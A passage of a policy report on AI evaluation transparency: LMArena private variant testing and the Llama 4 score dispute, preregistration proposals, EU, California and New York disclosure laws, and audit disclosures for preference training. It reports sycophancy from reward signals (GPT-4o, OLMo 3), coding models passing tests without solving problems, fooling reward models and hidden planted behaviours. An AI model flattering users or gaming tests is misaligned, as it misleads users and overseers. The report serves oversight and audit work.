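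The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

The figure of 27 is approximate. Models can give wrong answers about who made them, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Two of the 27 attributions rest on a single answer each. Some of the 27 names might refer to the same model, since the researchers themselves submitted one model under two names. The count could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify 14 other private models and may have missed variants that appeared only briefly.

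LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. It argues that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies test more because they develop more models. It adds that LMArena had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January. But LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

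### What picking the best score is worth

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants and each receives 3,000 votes. Their scores will differ only by luck, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 6.3 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will exceed the variants' true score by an average of 1.54 standard errors with 10 variants and 2.00 with 27.

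Now suppose the variants differ, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. About two-thirds of the variants would then have true scores within 20 points of the average. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the average variant's true score in each case.

| Variants tested | Equal variants: expected gain, all luck | Differing variants: expected gain | Part of that gain due to luck |
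|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |

When variants really differ, the best score is higher but luck contributes less to it, because a better variant can win without much luck. With 27 such variants, about 38 of the 42 points reflect a real preference among LMArena's voters.

This explains much of the dispute over the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, which assumed real differences between variants, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 variants, but the detailed account does not support that figure. LMArena objected, correctly, that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is more than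 four times the error after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the variants.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are much closer. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18 points for 50 equally strong variants, but it is an approximation that overestimates the gain. An exact calculation with the same error gives about 14 points.

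Even a gain of this size can matter on a crowded leaderboard. When the researchers submitted the same Cohere model under two names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models fell between the two scores. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, and its official ranks account for these margins. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck, especially if it announces the score without the margin. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, although some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the variants.

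Even when LMArena's voters really do prefer a model, it may not be better in general. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mixtures containing different shares of LMArena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 prompts taken from LMArena. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that an AI model had judged the 500 answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the fine-tuned model would have risen on the leaderboard. It does suggest that a developer can improve a model on this kind of prompt without improving it much elsewhere. Testing more variants also helps developers do this, because each variant gives them more user prompts.

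### The Llama 4 variant that people could not download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

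The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis, and users noticed that the released version did not. The released model was still fairly good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on a capabilities index, although that index and LMArena cover different sets of models.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests for people to inspect. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that LMArena was updating its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experimented with all kinds of versions. The same article notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models. Neowin reports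 that a Meta executive denied manipulating benchmark scores.

Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but readers couldn't tell from this that the company had tuned it for the kind of vote that produced the score. The closest medical parallel is a company that publishes a trial of one formulation of a drug and sells another. Luck is unlikely to account for a difference of 30 places, so new votes on the experimental version would probably have confirmed its high score, but people would still have learned little from them about the model they could download.

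Meta has not published the scores of its other private variants, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the experimental version because it scored best.

### Scoring the chosen variant afresh

When the paper came out, LMArena replied that it published scores only for models that developers released, which stopped them from simply reporting their highest test score. This response disappointed Willison. Developers could still test dozens of variants and leave most of the scores unpublished, which encouraged them to game the leaderboard and hid useful evidence about how well they were doing.

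LMArena's rule also leaves some luck in the published score if the developer chose which model to release based on its score. At the time, LMArena announced a pre-release model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 27 equally good variants and 2,000 votes each, the winner's score would be about 16 points too high on average. Another 2,000 votes for the winner would remove this error if LMArena counted only the new votes, but would only halve it if LMArena counted all 4,000.

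LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. That threshold looks too high, since luck raises the top score among 10 equally good variants by about three-quarters as much as it does among 27. LMArena also didn't say it would discard the old votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, but LMArena's reply included neither change in its plans.

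It is unclear whether Arena now uses the provisional label. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) does not mention the label between late April and late October 2026, though Arena may have introduced it earlier or described it elsewhere. Arena can rescore a model using only later votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month. It gave no reason in the log. In May it began counting a new type of vote and explained how it was correcting for two biases, including a tendency to favour the answer on the left. Dated entries like these let outsiders see when the scoring rules changed, much as a registry's history shows when investigators changed an outcome.

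A selectively reported score is easier to recheck on LMArena than in a clinical trial. Picking the best variant is legitimate if the developer releases that variant and LMArena scores it again from new votes. A drug company would need a new trial to find out whether its best outcome was a fluke.

### Preregistration and reporting standards for AI tests

Researchers have proposed broader remedies that borrow from medicine and psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments in which AI models replace human participants. Before collecting data, researchers would specify the exact model version, its settings, the full prompts, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried.

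To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways of testing AI models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a recently seen number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could find a version that supported almost any conclusion.

The history of earlier attempts is the part of the template most relevant to LMArena. If developers disclosed how many variants they had tested and how many votes each received, readers could estimate how much luck contributed to the best score. But they could not easily verify the number of variants. Vaccaro notes that an extra run of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher could therefore run the experiment, look at the results and then "preregister" it, which is much harder with a trial that has to enrol patients.

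Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard, and any checking would probably depend on them. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers use the template or whether it makes their reports more honest. Vaccaro cites psychology studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results, but careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, which could explain the difference. The evidence on trial registration has the same problem.

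*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for how developers' published model reports should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities that people could misuse. A report should identify the model version, explain how the developer graded the answers and give the uncertainty in the results. It should also state what findings would have contradicted its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. A developer that registered nothing could apparently satisfy this last request by saying so.

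Outsiders can use STREAM to score a published report. Developers can also show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers how clearly a developer describes a test, so a high score would not mean that the test was good or that the developer had reported every variant. McCaslin and colleagues' paper introduces the standard and does not establish whether it improves reporting. There is some reason for caution from medicine, where the five journals in COMPare all endorsed the CONSORT standards and still published many trials that broke them.

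STREAM does not cover randomised trials that test whether access to AI helps people perform a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, including a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. It also recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study. There is no evidence yet of this proposal's effect either.

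Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead present software that gathers published scores from many sources into a common format and flags missing information, so it doesn't rely on developers to fill in a new form. They don't ask developers to commit to anything before a test, and leave that to separate preregistration systems.

Of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate answers. When a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the outside reports supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers' reports supplied practically none. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could not compare it with another party's.

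These figures are a baseline, and repeating the count could show whether reporting improves. But the software can only examine published scores, so it can't find those of Meta's other variants, just as the Oxford tracker can't determine whether a trial is overdue if the sponsor never entered a completion date.

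## Disclosure rules for AI developers in Europe and the United States

Since August 2025, new laws have begun requiring developers of leading AI models to disclose how they train and test them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document the models for regulators and publish a summary of the content used to train them. In California, AB 2013 covers training data and SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the largest models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which closely follows SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

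Few of these duties concern preference training. In the table, "not mentioned" means that the rule has no specific requirement on the subject, and "large developers" are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU documentation form | EU public summary | California AB 2013 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | How the developer annotated its data | Not mentioned, apart from general data sources | Types of labels | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
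| Reward signals | What the model is designed to optimise for | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Summaries on catastrophic risk, from large developers | Same as SB 53 |
| Who may read it | EU and national regulators | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, except for redacted parts | Anyone, except for redacted parts |
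| When it is due | On request | At release, or by August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | Before release or a substantial modification | By release | By release |
| Who checks accuracy | The EU's AI Office, if it requests the form | The AI Office monitors, with no routine check specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A new state office monitors compliance, with no routine check specified |
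| Penalty for default | Fine | Fine | Not mentioned | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |

None of the five rules requires a developer to disclose how many variants it trained and set aside, or to file a training plan in advance. The closest equivalent to prospective registration is a disclosure statement that large developers must file before they develop a model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

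### What European regulators can read

The *Model Documentation Form* in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed questions about fine-tuning. Companies can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but companies that don't sign must still keep documentation.

Developers use the form to describe the main stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. The form's sample answer describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", or ten passes through the data. A developer could give a similar answer without revealing who supplied the preferences, what instructions those people followed or what kinds of answers they favoured. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal would arguably belong here, but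 a general description could easily omit how heavily OpenAI weighted the ratings.

Other items on the form give a regulator more information. Developers explain why they made the main design choices, how they annotated their data, and which models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. Together these answers could show part of a model's data lineage. The form has no item for test results. The code does have a separate safety chapter, but the European Commission says it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

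Companies that build products on a model receive basic facts, such as its architecture and the name of any earlier model it was fine-tuned from, but not the form's answers about training stages, design choices or annotation. To get the rest, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, must make a request that states its legal basis and purpose and covers only what is strictly necessary. National regulators have to go through the AI Office, and both must protect trade secrets. Outside auditors have no right to see the form.

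The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has both access to evidence and the power to act on it, while the peer reviewers in PRE-REPORT did not have both. But the form does not require anyone to compare a developer's answers with its training records.

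### Europe's public summaries

The summary of training content is public, but the EU designed it mainly to help people enforce copyright and data protection rights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the official template sorts data by source, including public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users and other AI models. Comparisons bought from a vendor would presumably count as private data, and ratings from chatbot users as user data. Neither has its own heading, so a reader might not learn that the developer used them for preference training.

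The template is more useful for tracing where training data came from, because a developer that trained on synthetic data has to list the models that generated it. An auditor worried about subliminal learning could use that list to identify a possible teacher model.

By January 2026, Blankvoort and his colleagues had found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They searched the web, the companies' legal pages and the documents published with each model. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The duty already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The search therefore can't show how developers would respond to the threat of a fine.

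The researchers found four summaries, for the SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria models, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each against up to 242 criteria, weighted by importance, and graded it for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Apertus, from a Swiss public initiative, did best, with an A and an A+. Phi-4's document got a D and an F. Microsoft answered one question, about whether it had trained on public data, by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

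These grades measure how well a developer completed the template. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, but neither had access to the training data, so they couldn't tell whether a developer had left anything out. A high grade can also reflect how little a developer had to disclose. Bria got a B+ and an A partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

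### Companies that fine-tune another company's model

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Preference training usually needs far less, so a company could change a model's behaviour considerably without having to document the change. A company above the threshold needs to document only its own changes.

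A summary for a fine-tuned model can therefore leave out the original model's training data. Bielik's developers fine-tuned it from a Mistral model, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. Someone reading about Bielik could learn where the Polish fine-tuning data came from without learning what the Mistral model was trained on. SmolLM3's summary also omitted details of the model it was based on, and the researchers weren't sure whether the law required those details.

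California's data law applies much more widely. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes how the system works or performs. The law sets no minimum for revenue or computing power, so a small company that applies preference training to a public model may have to describe its data in California even if it doesn't have to in Europe.

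### Catastrophic-risk reports in California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), computing power used for fine-tuning counts towards that total, but developers don't have to describe the fine-tuning itself. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

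Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. GPT-4o's flattery would be very unlikely to qualify, so the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the model's new reward signal or the lack of a sycophancy test.

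A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra either, because the requirement applies only once a model is released. If a large developer assesses catastrophic risks from using such a model internally, it must send a summary of the assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

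Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but, in that statement, did not promise to investigate. Fortune reported no official finding, so the alleged breach is unproven. The case still shows that outsiders can compare a company's actions with its published framework.

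Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only from a large developer. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish the basic report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

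The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. Each statement must name a person responsible for answering the office's questions, so the enforcer will know whom to contact, as it did in the medical cases where enforcement worked best. The department can also make rules to implement the law and might use them to require more detailed reports, although a rule on preference data would be hard to base on a law that doesn't mention it.

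Both states' laws may face a federal challenge. President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. His policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

Congress could instead add checks that the states lack. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Officials could request training data and model weights and use them to check a developer's account.

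### Label types and dates under AB 2013

AB 2013 is the only one of the American laws that deals directly with fine-tuning data. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, testing and validation. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least 12 items, including the sources or owners, the number of data points, any cleaning, and whether they used synthetic data.

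For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels. In preference training, the label records which answer the rater preferred, so "human preference between two answers" might be enough to meet this requirement. The reader would learn that the developer had used preference data, but not which answers people preferred or why.

Developers must also give the dates they first used the datasets. If the law had been in force in April 2025, these dates might have helped outsiders notice that OpenAI had started using thumbs-up ratings in a new way. But OpenAI could have replied that it had used such ratings before, or that a subtle update was not a substantial modification. It would not have had to disclose how much weight it gave the ratings.

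It is unclear how much detail the law requires. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to describe each dataset, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Legislators required only a summary instead, because detailed disclosures might let competitors work out which data a developer had used. Some developers may now argue that they can describe all their datasets together. The firm doubts that this fits the law's purpose, since a list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which dataset.

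Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries. But AB 2013 does not assign anyone to compare the summaries with the companies' records.

### Scores for post-training and data labour

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) includes 12 items on how companies acquire training data. Two concern data labour: the instructions given to people who produce data, and those people's pay, location and legal protections.

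On average, companies met 31% of these 12 items. IBM met all of them, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer 7. Anthropic met three and OpenAI one. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none of them, including the two on data labour.

Companies were somewhat more open about post-training, the stage that includes preference training. Seven of the 13 listed the abilities they trained for at that stage. Eight listed the safety measures they added, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well those measures worked. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions.

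Twelve companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell whether a high score came from training on those questions.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) can't show whether the new laws work, because it scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before any of the duties applied. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly on matters such as usage policies rather than training. Only 30% of the companies contacted for the index agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

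Contacting companies individually did seem to produce more information. After the researchers sent each company its initial scores, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of the increase came from correcting mistakes, and there was no comparison group. Still, companies often answered the detailed questions they received, much as many trial sponsors responded after receiving a letter.

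### The dispute over trade secrets

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The company argued in its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later said the law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops models (reported in Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

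xAI's suit relies on three parts of the US Constitution, as the privacy association IAPP explains. xAI argues that compulsory disclosure would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and the Fourteenth by being too vague to follow. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that California has given no guidance on how detailed a high-level summary must be.

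The claims about trade secrets and vagueness somewhat conflict. A developer that can comply by describing its data in very general terms need not reveal much of value to competitors. But the public also gains less from such a summary, just as it does from a vague registry entry.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract, since xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as secret. But he accepted that xAI could bring the case, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. The law may therefore have some force even though it names no penalty. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

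Jacqui Irwin, the legislator who wrote AB 2013, argued that consumers could use the summaries to compare AI systems. This argument is weak when applied to preference data, because few consumers could predict a chatbot's behaviour from a list of label types. An auditor could do more with the information, but might also need details that a company has better reason to keep secret.

IBM met every item on training data and methods in the index and still sells its models, which shows that some companies can disclose extensively. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness more than ordinary chatbot users do, and it spent only about $10 million developing the Granite model it described. A company that has spent far more on human judgements and reward models may have more to lose from disclosure.

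Another objection to disclosure is that attackers could exploit detailed information about a model's weaknesses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers make redactions needed to protect security or trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They make the initial decision about what to redact, and neither law assigns anyone to review it routinely.

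Wan and colleagues reply that some disclosures about security carry little risk. Anthropic and Google both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, even though they cited security as a reason for withholding other information. But a list of a reward model's errors would not be harmless, even if a general account of protective measures is. Europe's confidential form avoids much of this problem, but outsiders must rely on regulators to read it carefully.

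xAI has appealed. In July 2026, a group of 28 scholars and civil society organisations joined a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), published by a policy group that follows the case, expected the appeals court to rule later in the year. If xAI won only on vagueness, California could pass a more precise law. A ruling that even summaries of training data can be protected trade secrets would be a more serious obstacle, because instructions to raters and samples of preference data reveal much more.

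## The fine-tuning disclosures an outside auditor would need

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more detailed list of disclosures two years before these laws began to apply. The list covers how developers chose and trained raters, how they selected the examples raters saw, what type of feedback they collected, and how they controlled its quality, including how often raters agreed.

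For the reward model, the list includes the loss function (the formula developers try to minimise in training), how disagreement between raters is handled, and test results. For the finished model, it includes test results, among them those from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Other items cover earlier training, audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring the model after release.

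Casper and colleagues give a reason for each item but no filing dates, and they leave policy details to later work. Their list also assumes that people, not AI models or software, do the rating. An updated list would therefore add which models wrote and judged the answers, how any automatic checks work, which behaviour guidelines applied, how many variants the developer trained, and what changed since the last release. Several of these additions have stronger evidence behind them than the original items.

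### Disclosures supported by an experiment or incident

The strongest evidence for disclosing data lineage comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% afterwards.

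In nearly half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) bases this method on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned that tendency too. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with only these pairs, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers.

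An auditor who read the data would probably have missed the problem, because only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the 11 showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

A list of the source models, such as the one in Europe's public summary, wouldn't have been enough either, because it would have been the same for both sets of labels. The auditor would need to know which model wrote the preferred answers and which wrote the rejected ones, and then test both. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The difference in sycophancy within each pair, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The auditor would still have to think of testing for sycophancy.

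Experiments on subliminal learning also support disclosing a model's lineage, including the identity of any AI judge. Egler and colleagues' experiment with automated auditors is the best support for access to the preference data itself. The withdrawn GPT-4o update supports disclosing reward signals, launch tests and changes since the last release, though only in hindsight. Private testing on LMArena supports disclosing the number of variants tested.

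| What to file | Question it answers | When | Who sees it | How to check it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage: which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, and which judged them | Could another model have passed on a trait? | Before each round of training | Public: models and their roles. Auditor: the record for each answer | Measure how likely the named models are to write a sample of the answers | Traits that nobody has measured in the source models |
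| Preference data, and how the developer selected it | What did training reward? | Sealed before training, opened for the audit | Auditor, who picks the samples | Rerun parts of the training | Traits spread thinly across the data |
| Reward signals and their weights | What was the model learning to score well on? | Before training, and at every change | Public: the signals. Auditor: the weights | Read the training code and logs | How the signals interact |
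| Behaviour guidelines, launch tests and pass marks | Does a test cover each promised behaviour, and did the model pass? | Before the first results, which follow at release | Public: everything except the test questions. Auditor: the questions too | Run the tests on the released model | Faults that no test covers |
| Variants trained, and their scores | How much could choosing the best one have raised the published score? | Running log, with the total at release | Public: the number and main scores. Auditor: the log | Compare the log with computing records | Variants trained off the record |
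| Changes since the last release | What might explain a new fault? | Before release | Public: a summary. Auditor: full details | Compare the code and data behind the two releases | Which change caused the fault |

### Disclosures supported mainly by argument

Most of the original items rest on plausible reasoning about what could go wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, and that about half of the raters it described were Filipino or Bangladeshi. They also cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after preference training. But they say the cause of the bias was unclear, so these findings justify asking about raters without showing that the answers would predict a model's behaviour.

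Developers should disclose how they treat disagreement between raters, partly because it affects how far apart two answers score. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. If the developer keeps every judgement, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when A scores about 0.4 points above B, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers A. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins every recorded comparison, and training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. A wide gap could then outweigh another reward signal, such as one for accuracy, even though 40% of the raters preferred B.

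Automatic checks need similar scrutiny. A program that checks only the final answer to a math problem will reward a lucky guess, and a coding model may learn to pass the developer's tests without solving the user's problem. An auditor with the checking software could look for wrong answers that it accepts.

| What to file | Question it answers | When | Who sees it | How to check it | What stays hidden |
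|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer chose, trained and instructed raters, including AI judges | Whose judgements shaped the model, and what were they supposed to reward? | Before collecting judgements | Public: a summary. Auditor: full instructions | Interview raters and inspect vendors' records | Preferences that raters don't notice in themselves |
| Type of feedback | How much did each judgement record? | Before collecting judgements | Public | Inspect a sample | Why a rater preferred an answer |
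| Quality control and rater agreement | How reliable are the judgements, and which did the developer discard? | Rules beforehand, results after each batch | Public: agreement rates. Auditor: discarded batches | Have new raters judge a sample | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Reward model's loss function and treatment of disagreement | Did training exaggerate a narrow majority? | Before training the reward model | Public: the method. Auditor: the code | Retrain the reward model on a sample | Which qualities it learned to reward |
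| Tests of the reward model | Which bad answers score well? | Before optimisation | Auditor | Score the auditor's own examples | Errors that appear only after long optimisation |
| Automatic checks | Can a bad answer pass? | Before optimisation | Public: what they check. Auditor: the software | Try to fool them | Faults outside the checked part of an answer |

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can describe many safety measures without helping anyone copy a model, and can show auditors the rest privately. The tables follow this principle. For example, a developer should keep confidential any list of answers that fool its reward model, but can safely tell the public that it used thumbs-up ratings.

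### What open developers already release

The Allen Institute has shown that a developer can publish much of this. OLMo 3's weights, training data and intermediate versions are public, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each stage. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs to test a new training method, and each run took about 40 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Blank and colleagues needed the intermediate versions to show that the rise in sycophancy came from preference training.

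Even an open model's release can omit an important detail. The Allen Institute also published the preference data for Tülu 3, but the data doesn't show which model wrote each answer, so Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate how sycophantic those models were on average. The developer presumably had this information when it generated the answers, and recording it takes one extra column.

These releases are much weaker evidence about human judgements. An AI judge picked the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and for about half of OLMo 3's preference data, and in most of OLMo 3's other pairs the larger model's answer was assumed to be better. The releases therefore don't fix the lack of fully open human preference data that Lambert noted. The chip company NVIDIA released the largest recent human datasets, under the name HelpSteer.

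Contracts are part of the reason for this gap. Lambert says data vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from publishing the data they buy. Such terms need not stop an auditor from inspecting the data in confidence, but the developer might have to negotiate permission before signing the contract. By the time a regulator asks, it could be too late to get the vendor's agreement or find the raters.

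### Checking a filing against the training run

Auditors can check some entries by reading code, interviewing raters and comparing a vendor's invoices with the number of judgements reported in a filing. Technical methods can add evidence that the documents and the model are genuine.

The simplest method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its confidential rater instructions before training, and an auditor could later check that it had received the same instructions. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signing such records and tying them to a specific model file. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the instructions since the fingerprint was published, but not that raters had followed them.

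An auditor can repeat parts of a training run to check whether the developer trained on the data it filed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. A model tends to fit data it has just seen especially well, so the auditor checks each copy for that pattern and repeats the training for any suspicious stretches. Checking for the pattern takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

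The method can miss small additions of data, including ones that plant a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, including optimisation against a reward model, because the model's own answers become training data that nobody can list in advance. The method might work for direct preference optimisation, which can use a fixed set of answer pairs, but Choi and colleagues tested it on ordinary language-model training.

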